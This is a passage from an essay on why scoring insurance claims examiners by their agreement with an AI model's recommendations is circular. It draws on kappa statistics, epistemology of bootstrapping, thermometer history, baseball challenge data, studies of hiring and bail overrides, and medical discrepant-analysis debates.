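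If the insurer adjudicated enough claims to estimate m, the manager could put limits on each examiner's accuracy. If m is 90%, the examiner who agreed with the model on 97% of claims must have an accuracy between 87% and 93%, and she can't have caught more than 30 of every 100 model errors. Her colleague, who agreed with the model on 88% of claims, could have an accuracy anywhere from 78% to 98%.

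### Why Cohen's kappa doesn't solve the problem

Statisticians have long known that raw agreement can be misleading. If two people each denied 90% of claims by drawing lots, they would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Let E be the agreement expected if both judges answered at random while keeping their own proportions of yes and no. Then:

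κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is a sensible way to correct for chance agreement, but it doesn't correct for the model's errors. Suppose that half of the 1,000 claims deserve denial, and that the examiner and the model each wrongly deny claims as often as they wrongly approve them, so that E is 50%. The first examiner's kappa is then 0.72, a perfect examiner's is 0.80, and that of an examiner who always accepts the model's answer is 1.00. The order is the same as before because kappa still compares the examiner with the model, not with the correct answer.

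*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) notes that if an annotator's answers count as the ground truth, agreement with the annotator is the same as accuracy, and kappa is accuracy corrected for chance. In that study, people supplied the ground truth and language models were tested against it. An insurer that computes kappa to grade its examiners against its model is treating the model's answers as the ground truth.

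Kappa doesn't protect against copying either. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if one judge copies another with some probability, and otherwise answers at random in the same proportions as the other, kappa equals the probability of copying. An examiner who copied 72% of the recommendations and tossed a coin for the rest would have a kappa of 0.72 and an agreement rate of 86%, the same as the examiner who reads every file. But about 79% of his decisions would be right, compared with 95% of hers.

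Kappa can also be very low when nearly all cases have the same answer. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels on a sample of 25 records of AI systems at work. They agreed on 92.6% of labels, but their kappa was only 0.067, because almost everything was labelled "correct". *Measuring agreement among several raters* calls this mix of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. The study of AI scientists therefore also reports an adjusted version of kappa. For yes/no decisions, the adjusted figure is 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, so it ranks examiners in the same order as the agreement rate does.

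The insurer could also mark each answer right or wrong and calculate kappa on those marks instead of on the answers. Geirhos and colleagues call this measure error consistency. It is zero for the first examiner when she judges every claim independently, and it rises to 0.56 if she accepts half of the recommendations unread. The insurer could use it to detect deference or shared blind spots, but only with many claims where it already knows the right answer. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the uncertainty around an estimate of error consistency still spanned about 0.2 with 400 cases, and it was wider when both judges were nearly always right.

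### An agreement rate with the right label

*HOLogicBench*, a test of how well language models reason about legal and financial rules, includes a human review of a model's output that closely resembles the examiner's job. To find out what kinds of mistakes the tested models made, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read 320 of the models' answers and classify any errors. One human reviewer then went through 64 of these classifications with Astra's verdict in view. The reviewer also had the facts, the rules, the full answer and supporting formal evidence, and was warned not to treat Astra's verdict as authoritative.

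The reviewer fully agreed with Astra on 46 of the 64 (71.9%) and partly agreed on the other 18. On the narrower question of whether the answer contained any definite error, the two agreed on 57 (89.1%). Wu and colleagues state that these figures measure agreement between a reviewer and a model's annotations "rather than annotation accuracy", and that the reviewer could see the annotations. They use "accuracy" for the test itself, whose correct answers a proof checker has verified.

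The comparison was meant to check Astra, not to grade the reviewer, but the same 57 out of 64 could have been used for either. The reviewer may have deferred to Astra in some cases. Objecting took more work, since the instructions required the reviewer to cite evidence and propose a correction for anything short of full agreement, but the figures can't show whether this made a difference. On the yes/no question, the reviewer and Astra disagreed seven times, so one of them may have been right on up to seven more answers than the other, or about 11 percentage points, but the agreement rate doesn't show which one.

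## The argument that the score is circular, premise by premise

An agreement rate leaves open whether the examiner or the model was right. A stronger complaint about grading examiners this way is that it is circular: the manager has to assume that the model is right in order to find out whether the people who check the model are doing their job. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Every override lowers an examiner's score, just as an error would.
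2. An override is an error only if the recommendation was right.
3. The insurer pays for review in order to find out whether the recommendation was right.
4. The manager takes the correct answers from the model and has no independent check on them.

Therefore, the score can't show that review works.

Overrides lower the score by definition, but a manager may decline to treat a low score as bad work. naviHealth's spokesperson described something like this, saying that supervisors looked into the possible reasons when a case manager missed the company's length-of-stay target. The argument doesn't apply to a supervisor who looks at the patients' conditions and accepts that some long stays were necessary, because she is using evidence from outside the model.

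The claim that an override is an error only if the recommendation was right holds for yes/no decisions. When the decision is an amount, the examiner and the model can both be wrong. Suppose the model values the kitchen repair at $9,000 and it costs $12,000. An examiner who pays $6,000 has overridden a wrong recommendation and made things worse. But the score still doesn't separate better overrides from worse ones. An examiner who pays $11,000 is closer to the true cost than the model, yet she gets the same score as a colleague who pays $7,000, because both differ from the model by $2,000.

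So the argument mostly depends on what review is for, and on whether anything independent of the model stands behind the score.

### Circular, noisy and biased standards

Every reference standard contains mistakes, so a critic has to show more than that the model makes them.

Suppose a senior examiner grades junior examiners by redoing their claims, and she makes random errors on one in ten. Her answers are a noisy standard. The juniors will all lose some points they deserved, but with enough claims the better examiners will still score higher. If the senior examiner instead leans towards denying claims, her answers are a biased standard, and examiners who pay valid claims will look worse than they are. Someone who knew the size of the bias could correct for it.

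In both cases the junior's job is to decide claims, and the senior's mistakes only make it harder to measure how well she does it. But an examiner who reviews a model's recommendations is there to catch the model's mistakes. If the manager uses the model as the standard, the examiner loses a point for each mistake she catches.

The formula for independent errors, A = rm + (1 − r)(1 − m), shows the difference between noise and circularity, because A stays the same if r and m trade places. An examiner who is right on 95% of claims agrees 86% of the time with a model that is right on 90%. So does an examiner who is right on 90% of claims and works with a model that is right on 95%. The first examiner raises her company's accuracy by five points, and the second lowers it by five. If the standard were only noisy, the manager could learn more by collecting more claims. Here, even a million claims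 would only measure the 86% more precisely, and the manager still couldn't tell which examiner the company has.

This doesn't make the score empty. A manager who knew from some other source that the model was right on 90% of claims could solve the formula for r:

r = (A − (1 − m)) / (2m − 1) = (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95

The calculation still assumes that the examiner judges every claim and that her errors are independent of the model's. It also needs a value for m, which agreement rates can't supply.

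### The morning paper and the fuel gauge

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who isn't sure he has remembered a train's departure time correctly, and who checks by calling to mind the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The extra copies would match the first whether the story was true or false. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* records the lesson that justification consists in "appealing to something independent".

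A manager does much the same by taking examiners' 97% agreement with the model as a sign that the model is accurate, when the examiners have been accepting its recommendations unread. If the manager then cites the same 97% as a sign that the examiners are good, the manager is using each as evidence for the other.

The usual name for this kind of reasoning comes from William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. In the less obvious kind that Alston describes, the conclusion isn't among the premises, but anyone who asserts them is already relying on it. His example is an attempt to show that sense perception is reliable by compiling its track record. You believe that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I check by looking. After many such checks, I find that, say, 97% of perceptual beliefs were true.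 But I used my eyes for every check, and a camera wouldn't help, since someone has to look at the photograph.

The manager's file on an examiner is also a track record. Each entry gives her decision and the correct decision, which comes from the model. For example, she denied the first claim and paid the second, and the file lists denial as correct for both.

Alston didn't think that this kind of circularity always ruins an argument. If perception is in fact reliable, the checks may be justified even though nobody has first proved it reliable, and they can then support the conclusion. However, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports, he conceded that a believer in crystal balls could say the same, so a track record of this kind doesn't help anyone tell trustworthy sources from the rest, which is what the manager is trying to do. Alston also had reason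 to be lenient about perception, because people seem to have nothing else to check it with. He calls such a source "basic". A claims model isn't basic, because the insurer can send a plumber to look at the kitchen.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented the case of Roxanne, who drives a car whose fuel gauge works, although she has no evidence that it does. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) tells a version in which she sees on the first day that the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was correct. She does the same for nine more days. From this record of ten correct readings out of ten, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but they disagree about where she went wrong.

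Bootstrapping can happen with perception as well as with gauges. The philosopher Stewart Cohen raises the problem for the view that a table's looking red is enough to justify believing that it is red, without any evidence about one's colour vision. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* sets out his example. Someone turns over a series of coloured cards, notes each time that the card looks red and is red, and concludes that their colour vision is good. They never tested it independently.

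The manager could reply that there is no circle, because Roxanne used the gauge to certify the gauge, whereas the manager uses the model to grade a person. In answer to the puzzle about Roxanne, Barnett defends, with qualifications, the view that nothing is specially wrong with consulting a doubtful source about its own reliability. The mistake, on this view, is to trust the source about anything before you have reason to think it reliable. If he is right, Roxanne went wrong on the first morning, when she believed the tank was full. An insurer that hasn't tested its model makes the same mistake when it relies on the model's output about a kitchen, whoever it then grades.

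Most insurers have probably tested their models, but a good overall record gives a manager little reason to believe the model on the claims in dispute. In the running example, the model is right on 90% of all claims but on only 45 (32%) of the 140 that the examiner overrides. A competent examiner tends to override the model where it is weakest, and these are the claims on which the manager most needs an independent answer.

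Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, gives a different diagnosis that applies whether or not the model has a good record. He starts from the old idea that an investigation which can't undermine a conclusion can't support it either. In his example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing false ones if he hasn't. The king knows beforehand that he will hear nothing to suggest the jester isn't a ladies' man. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation, and argues that the king learns nothing about the jester even if every story happens to be true.

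When a manager uses the model's answers as the standard, the model would score 100% whether it was right on every claim or on none. An examiner can score lower, so the score does test her in some way. But the more of the model's errors she catches, the lower her score, so no agreement rate could show that she is good at catching them.

### How scientists chose a thermometer without already having one

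The argument may prove too much, since applied strictly it would prevent anyone from grading anybody. If the insurer can't trust the model until something else has checked it, then it presumably can't trust the senior examiner or the plumber either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this worry back to the ancient sceptics, who called it the problem of the criterion. You can rely on a source only once you know that it is reliable, and you can know that only once you know that some of what it told you is true.

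Yet people have built good standards without a trusted one to check them against, as they did with the thermometer. A liquid thermometer works because the liquid expands as it warms. To check whether mercury expands evenly, you would have to compare its expansion with the true temperature, and you would need a thermometer you already trusted to do that. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes the same difficulty with gases, which scientists came to prefer before they had the theory that justified the choice.

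NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of notes on the book of that name by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, gives readings from thermometers filled with three different liquids. All three read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, because their makers set them that way. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Anyone who takes either mercury or alcohol as the standard will find the other wrong by six degrees. Likewise, when the examiner and the model disagree, which one appears wrong depends on which is taken as the standard.

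Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) offers the best reply to the charge that a standard is worthless without a prior standard. To escape this problem, scientists began with the bodily sense of hot and cold, which everyone knew was crude. They built instruments that mostly agreed with it but were finer and steadier. Then they used the instruments to correct the sense itself, for example when a cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer though its temperature hardly changes. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each standard helps people build a better one, which may then show where the earlier one was wrong.

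In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between thermometer fluids without assuming that any of them expanded evenly. He varied how he built thermometers of one type and checked whether their readings still agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave increasingly different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different pressures stayed close together. A type of thermometer whose readings disagree with each other can't be right, so the test could rule out a fluid, though the agreement among air thermometers didn't prove that air was right.

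Agreement between different methods also counted as evidence when no single method was well trusted. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how far small pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics proposed alternatives, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or using an air thermometer. According to NYU, Chang judges that each alternative was as poorly established as Wedgwood's scale, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. This agreement was evidence because the cooling of an object and the expansion of air are different physical processes, and nothing forced the results to match.

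In all of this work, a disagreement could count against any of the instruments, including the one people trusted at the time, and no thermometer's reading changed to match another's. Grading an examiner by her agreement with a recommendation she has read removes both safeguards, because a disagreement counts only against her and she is rewarded for changing her answer to match.

If an examiner decides without seeing the model's recommendation, her agreement with it is some evidence that the decision is correct. In the running example, she and the model agree on 860 of 1,000 claims and are both right on 855 of them, so 99.4% of their shared decisions are correct. If she starts accepting half of the recommendations without checking them, they agree on 930 claims, but only 94.4% of the shared decisions are correct.

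Conventionalism, one of the attitudes to thermometers listed in the NYU notes, would defeat the argument that the score is circular. A conventionalist holds that people may choose any instrument as the standard, and temperature is then whatever it reads. An insurer could likewise announce that the right decision on a claim is whatever the model recommends. Examiners who departed from the model would then be wrong by definition, so the score would no longer be circular, but the examiners would have nothing to review.

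### Umpires and the strike zone

Baseball has come close to this arrangement, and it works. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. Cameras track the same pitches, and since the start of the 2026 season, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge a call and have the tracking system decide it. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team starts with two challenges and keeps each one that succeeds. The league defines the zone by measurement. It is 17 inches wide, the width of home plate, and its top is at 53.5% of the batter's height.

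Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) counts 4,452 challenges in regular-season games. The system overturned the umpire's call in 2,373 of them, or 53.3%. Catchers won 59.4% of their challenges and batters 47.4%. These percentages aren't the umpires' error rates, since players challenge only the calls that look wrong to them. Still, nobody seems to think the league is reasoning in a circle when it counts an overturned call as the umpire's mistake.

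Engineers can measure the tracking system's error without relying on the system or an umpire, because where a ball crossed the plate is a physical fact. They could send balls through a frame at a surveyed position and compare that position with the tracking data. Suppose they found that the system was almost always accurate to within half an inch (an invented figure). The league could then ignore calls on pitches that passed within half an inch of the strike zone's edge and hold umpires responsible for the rest, such as a strike called on a ball four inches outside.

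The score would still contain only the machine's answers, but independent evidence would support them. So the claim that nothing independent enters has to be true of both the standard and how the organisation chose it.

The umpire's job also differs from the examiner's. The umpire makes the call before anyone has seen the machine's answer, as in tennis, where a tracking system can overturn the call. The machine is used to check the umpire, who is not employed to find the machine's mistakes.

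Some of the questions an insurance examiner decides can be checked against records. Whether the policy had lapsed on the day the pipe burst is one of them, and a model that reads dates well could fairly grade examiners on it. Whether the damage came from a slow leak is harder to settle, because no one can measure that directly afterwards.

### When people override and are wrong

According to the argument, an insurer pays for review to find out whether the model is right. A sceptic could agree that this is the purpose but reply that people are bad at judging this, and there is serious evidence that they are.

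In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruit for one kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They showed recruiters the colour and encouraged them to use it, but let them hire whom they liked. The typical worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training, so length of stay was a sensible measure of a good hire. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

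The researchers then looked at recruiters who hired against the test. They counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. A recruiter's exception rate was this count divided by the largest number of exceptions possible given who had applied. The average rate was 22%. Among recruiters at the same location, those whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. A firm whose recruiters were at the 10th percentile of exception rates would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose recruiters were at the 90th.

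Recruiters might have made exceptions to choose people who would leave sooner but work harder, or because that month's green applicants were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues checked both possibilities. In the firms that recorded output per hour, recruiters who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive workers. To test the second possibility, the researchers looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over and then hired in a later month. Those passed over for a red applicant stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant did. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is imprecise.

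The study's main weakness is that it has no record of job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same as one who ignored them. The result held up when the researchers kept only the months with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes refusals a less likely explanation. The researchers also caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs.

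Bail is harder to study because nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using data on 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended detaining roughly the riskiest 16%. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The law required them to consider only whether the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended.

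The method relies on the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random:

- Take all defendants below some risk score. Some judges released nearly all of them and others released fewer.
- Plot each judge's misconduct rate among the defendants released against the share released, and extend the line to 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would have been if every defendant below that score had gone free, which is what the algorithm would do with its cut-off set there.
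- Repeat this for other risk scores, and compare each judge with the algorithm at the cut-off that releases the same share of defendants as the judge did.

The last step means a lenient judge isn't marked down for leniency. The random assignment matters because without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

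With it, they estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The people the judges released were riskier on average than defendants as a whole. Of those released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone.

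The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often a judge overrode the algorithm and how good the judge was, and the better and worse judges overrode it for similar-looking defendants. The difference seems to be how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the worse ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. But the judges' performance persisted over time, so the better ones weren't merely lucky.

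### The case for penalising disagreement anyway

Given these studies, the agreement score is easier to defend as a way to reduce overrides than as a measure of how good reviewers are. If most overrides do harm, an organisation might want fewer of them, and a penalty would probably reduce them. The score doesn't need to distinguish good overrides from bad ones for that purpose.

Suppose the insurer has ten examiners who each override the model on 14% of claims. One is the good examiner from the running example, whose overrides correct 9.5% of claims and spoil 4.5%. The other nine are wrong on 70% of their overrides, so they each correct 4.2% of claims and spoil 9.8%. If a penalty halves every examiner's correct and mistaken overrides, each weak examiner's accuracy rises by 2.8 points and the good one's falls by 2.5. If they all handle the same number of claims, the insurer's overall accuracy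 rises by about 2.3 points. Exempting the good examiner would increase that gain only to about 2.5 points.

I think this is a strong argument, and someone who dislikes agreement scores shouldn't wave it away.

 It applies with most force where overrides are also a route for prejudice, as the judges' survey answers suggest they sometimes are.

But the argument depends on knowing that 70% of the weak examiners' overrides were wrong, and nobody can learn that from agreement rates. All ten examiners score 86%. If the proportions were reversed, with nine good examiners and one weak one, they would still all score 86%, and the same penalty would lower the insurer's accuracy by about two points.

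The two studies also had different results on whether override rates identify the worse decision-makers. In hiring, recruiters who made more exceptions got worse results, so a firm that ranked its recruiters by how closely they followed the test would have been roughly right. In the bail court, a ranking by agreement would have been almost no guide to skill. An insurer can't tell from its agreement rates which of these two cases it resembles.

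Hoffman and colleagues and Angelova and colleagues could discover all this only because they judged overrides by how long workers stayed and whether defendants missed court or were arrested. If Hoffman and colleagues had graded recruiters by the test's colour rating of the applicants they hired, every exception would have been a bad hire by definition. Grading by outcomes has its own problems, but it can show that the person was right and the model wrong. The best evidence against human overrides therefore comes from outcome data, which an agreement score leaves out.

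An organisation with this evidence also has more direct remedies than grading people on agreement. It can stop asking for review where review does harm, or openly restrict who may override the model. Angelova and colleagues raise the possibility of constraining the least skilled judges and teaching them what the best judges pay attention to. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving recruiters more feedback on how their hires turned out, or tying their pay more closely to performance.

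### When agreement is a fair test

Agreement with the model is a fair test of an examiner's judgement if someone has measured the model's accuracy by other means, on the same kind of claims, and found that its error rate is small compared with the differences the manager wants to detect. Suppose adjudicators find that the model is right on 99.5% of small claims for broken windows. An examiner who disagrees with it on 10% of them must be wrong on between 9.5% and 10.5%, whether or not her errors overlap with the model's. The range is much wider across all the insurer's claims, because the model is wrong on 10% of them.

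A low score on the window claims is a bad sign whether or not the examiner saw the recommendations. A high score means much less if she saw them, because she may have copied them. To learn something from high scores, the insurer would have to hide the recommendation until she had decided, as happens with an umpire's call.

Disagreement must also be able to count as evidence against the model. If examiners who decide separately keep disagreeing with it on one type of window, someone should adjudicate a few of those claims and correct the standard if the examiners are right. Models and claims both change, so an accuracy figure from last year's tests may no longer hold.

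Many insurers would have trouble meeting these conditions in ordinary work. If the model settles the easy claims itself and passes only the doubtful ones to examiners, the examiners never see the claims on which agreement would be a fair test. The insurer could still mix some easy claims into the examiners' queues as a test.

None of these conditions is necessary if the insurer only wants to know whether examiners follow the model. Agreement measures that directly, and the score should then be called a compliance score.

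Even on the window claims, agreement with the model measures whether an examiner can decide a claim, not whether she can catch the model's mistakes. The model gets five of every 1,000 wrong, and an examiner who catches all five scores below one who accepts every recommendation. The insurer could reasonably use agreement to decide whether a trainee is ready to handle claims, but not which of its experienced examiners is best at reviewing the model.

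## How the score hides the model's errors

An insurer could stop counting overrides as errors and instead have a senior examiner reopen each overridden claim to decide whether the override was correct. This is much fairer to a good examiner, because she gets credit for the mistakes she catches. It also takes little extra work, since examiners agree with the model on most claims. But nobody would reopen the claims on which they agreed, and those include every model error that an examiner missed or copied.

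Medical statisticians argued about the same shortcut in the 1990s.

### Retesting only the disagreements

Laboratories often have to compare a new test for an infection with an older, imperfect one, and the older test's mistakes can make the new test look much worse than it is. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test that detects 98% of infections but appears to detect only 67.1% because of such mistakes. Some laboratories therefore ran a third test on the specimens where the first two disagreed, and corrected the old result if the third test contradicted it. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution.

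The earlier FDA example of 220 patients also shows what goes wrong here:

1. The old and new tests agree on 211 patients. Nobody retests them, so the laboratory counts the new test as right on all 211, although both tests are wrong on seven.
2. The tests disagree on nine patients. A perfect third test shows that the new test is right on eight of them.
3. The laboratory corrects the old test's result for those eight. The new test now appears to be right on 219 of 220 patients, or 99.5%.

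The new test is actually right on 212 patients, or 96.4%. Before any retesting, it agreed with the old test on 95.9% of patients, which was closer to its true accuracy than the figure after retesting.

The retesting can show that an apparent error in the new test wasn't one, but it can't reveal an error that both tests make. It can therefore raise the new test's score but never lower it.

Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, criticised discrepant analysis in *The Lancet* in 1996. According to Hawkins and colleagues, people then disagreed about whether its upward bias roughly cancels the errors introduced by the old test, making it better than using the original estimates. They conclude that there is no general answer. Discrepant analysis always raises the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but either the raised or the original estimate may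 be closer to the truth. This depends on how the old test's mistakes are spread among infected and uninfected patients, and among those the new test got right and wrong. Retesting only the disagreements doesn't give enough information about that spread to tell which estimate is closer.

The FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by using a third test only on the cases where two tests disagree, even if the third test is perfect. It says a laboratory must also retest at least some of the cases where the two tests agreed. It adds that repeating either of the original tests gives no useful information about performance. An insurer would have a similar problem if it settled overrides by running the same model again.

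Laboratories still retest only disagreements. In *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system*, a new test for sexually transmitted infections disagreed with the comparison methods on 53 of 313 specimens. The researchers ran a third test on 52 of those, which supported the new test 34 times and the comparison method 18 times. This is good evidence that the comparison methods made mistakes, though the third test used the same DNA preparation and could have repeated any error in it. The third test provides no evidence about the 260 specimens on which the methods agreed.

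### When the model's answer is part of the standard

Suppose a laboratory evaluates a new blood test for pneumonia by comparing its results with the diagnoses of a panel of doctors. If the doctors see the test's result before making each diagnosis, it may sway them, and the test will then seem more accurate than it is. Statisticians call this incorporation bias, which arises when the test under study forms part of the reference standard.

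The FDA warns against comparing a new test with any procedure that uses the new test's own result, because the comparison will tend to overestimate agreement. The agency objects even if the result only determines which patients get a further test. When experts construct a reference standard, the agency wants them to do so independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

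An insurer that evaluates its model against its examiners' final decisions runs into incorporation bias, because whenever an examiner adopts a recommendation unread, the insurer is comparing the model's output with itself. In the running example, the model is right on 90% of claims. If the examiner judges every claim, her decisions match the model's on 86%, so the comparison makes the model look slightly worse than it is. If she defers on half of the claims, the figure rises to 93%, and if she defers on nine in ten, it rises to 98.6%, although the model is still right on only 90%.

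### An audit that opens only the overrides

A senior examiner who adjudicates every override would correct some of this, because she would stop treating the examiner as automatically right. Assume that her adjudications are perfect, and that the examiner picks the claims on which she defers more or less at random. The senior examiner discovers a model error only if the examiner judged the claim herself, got it right, and the model got it wrong. Out of N claims, she will find:

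errors found = N(1 − d) × r(1 − m)

With 1,000 claims, m at 0.90 and r at 0.95, this is 95(1 − d). If she then assumes that the model was right on every claim that she didn't reopen, she gets the following results:

| Deference share (d) | Overrides | Model errors found (of 100) | Estimated model accuracy | Examiner's wrong decisions found | Actual wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 95 | 90.5% | 45 | 50 |
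| 0.5 | 70 | 47.5 | 95.25% | 22.5 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9.5 | 99.05% | 4.5 | 95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 |

The audit works well when the examiner judges every claim and her errors are independent of the model's. The senior examiner finds 95 of the 100 model errors, and her estimate of the model's accuracy is only half a point too high. Here, resolving the disagreements brings the estimate much closer to the truth than the 86% she would get from plain agreement.

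As deference increases, both the model and the examiner look better. At a deference share of 0.9, the insurer makes nearly twice as many wrong decisions as it does at zero, but the senior examiner finds a tenth as many as at zero. If an insurer replaced its agreement score with this audit, it would stop penalising examiners for correct overrides, but it still wouldn't penalise them for copying wrong recommendations.

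In this example, the senior examiner can't detect deference from the share of overrides that are right. When the examiner judges every claim, she is right on 95 of 140 overrides, or 68%. When she defers at random on nine claims in ten, she is right on average on 9.5 of 14, which is also 68%, because she makes fewer right and wrong overrides in the same proportion.

Errors can also stay hidden when nobody defers. The second examiner from the earlier example read every file but, like the model, often mistook burst pipes for slow leaks, so he corrected only 40 of its 100 errors. An audit of his overrides would count only those 40 and put the model's accuracy at 96%. The senior examiner would probably miss a whole type of error, because the model's mistakes about burst pipes would rarely appear among the overrides.

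For yes/no claims, auditing the overrides gives the exact net number of wrong decisions the examiner's review has prevented (95 − 45 = 50 in the running example), whatever the other 860 claims contain. An insurer can use this figure to judge whether its review is worth the cost, but not to find out how many errors remain.

### What a low override rate can mean

Managers sometimes take a low override rate as a sign that the model is good. It may be, since examiners have little to correct if the model is nearly always right. They also correct very little if they have stopped reading the files. The override rate is the product of how often examiners judge a claim and how often they disagree with the model when they do:

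override rate = (1 − d) × (1 − A)

A is again the agreement rate on the claims the examiner judges. The rate can be low because either factor is small, and auditing the overrides may not show which one.

Suppose an insurer has two offices that each handle 10,000 claims with their own model. In Leeds, the model is right on 90% of claims. The examiners would be right on 95% if they judged every claim themselves, but they defer to the model on nine claims in ten. In Bristol, the model is right on 99.05% of claims, and the examiners read every file and are right on 99.55%.

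Each office produces about 140 overrides. A perfect adjudicator would find about 95 right and 45 wrong in each office, and would estimate that both models were right on 99.05% of claims. That estimate is correct for Bristol, which has made about 45 wrong decisions, but not for Leeds, which has made 950. To tell the offices apart, someone would have to review some of the claims on which people and the model agreed.

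A manager in Leeds would also have trouble noticing if the model got worse. If a run of storms brought in unfamiliar claims and the model's error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, an examiner who handles 200 claims a week and judges them all would go from 28 overrides a week to 46, and somebody would probably ask why. An examiner with the same workload who defers to the model on nine claims in ten would go from about three overrides to about five, while the model's errors on her claims rose from 20 a week to 40.

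A high override rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from a bad model, a careless examiner or an unusually difficult queue. But it at least gives an adjudicator plenty of cases to examine.

### What people find when they examine disagreements

Three studies show what disagreements between people and models can reveal. The people in these studies made their original decisions or labels without seeing the model's answer, so their disagreements with it are probably more numerous and more informative than an insurer's overrides would be.

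In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets, the labelled examples on which researchers grade models. For each test set, they trained a model or used an existing one to estimate how likely each label was to be correct, then flagged the most doubtful labels. Five online workers examined each flagged example, or each of a random sample of them in the two largest test sets. The workers could choose the original label, the model's preferred label, both or neither. The researchers counted the original label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

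On average across the ten collections, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, but the share varied widely. Workers rejected 15 of 100 flagged labels in a collection of handwritten digits and 275 of 307 in a collection of sound clips. An organisation that assumed either the person or the model was usually right in a disagreement would do badly on one of these two collections.

A wrong label also didn't mean the model was right. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the workers examined 5,440 flagged labels and upheld the original 46% of the time. A majority preferred the model's label in only 26% of cases. In the remaining 27%, they chose both labels or neither, or couldn't form a majority. An insurer that counts every override as a win for either the examiner or the model couldn't record such cases. For example, a claim may be partly covered when the examiner and the model were split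 between full payment and denial.

Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average. They call this a lower bound because they didn't check labels that the model rated plausible. Some of those labels could be mistakes the model had learned to repeat. On the mislabelled examples they found, larger models did better than smaller ones when judged by the original wrong labels, but worse when judged by the corrected ones. A model that imitates people well may also imitate their mistakes, and an audit that checks only disagreements will then miss them.

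Disagreement with a model can be a very efficient way to find human errors. Bannach-Brown, Przybyła and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithms for systematic review*, were collecting research on animal models of depression and had to decide which of 70,365 records were relevant. Two people independently screened 5,749 of the records, and a third settled any differences. The researchers then trained a model on these decisions and had it score each record without using that record's own label in training. An experienced reviewer reassessed the records, starting with those where the model's score and the human decision were furthest apart, and stopped after the human decision had been right five times in a row.

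The reviewer reassessed 75 records and agreed with the model on 47 of them. In 36 of the 47, the screeners had wrongly excluded a relevant study, which is the more serious mistake in this kind of research. The model therefore exposed errors that remained after two independent screeners and a referee had checked the records, and finding them took 75 extra readings. However, only one person did the reassessment, and the order of the list marked each record as suspect. The errors found amount to 0.8% of the 5,749 records, and Bannach-Brown and colleagues say the true rate is probably higher.

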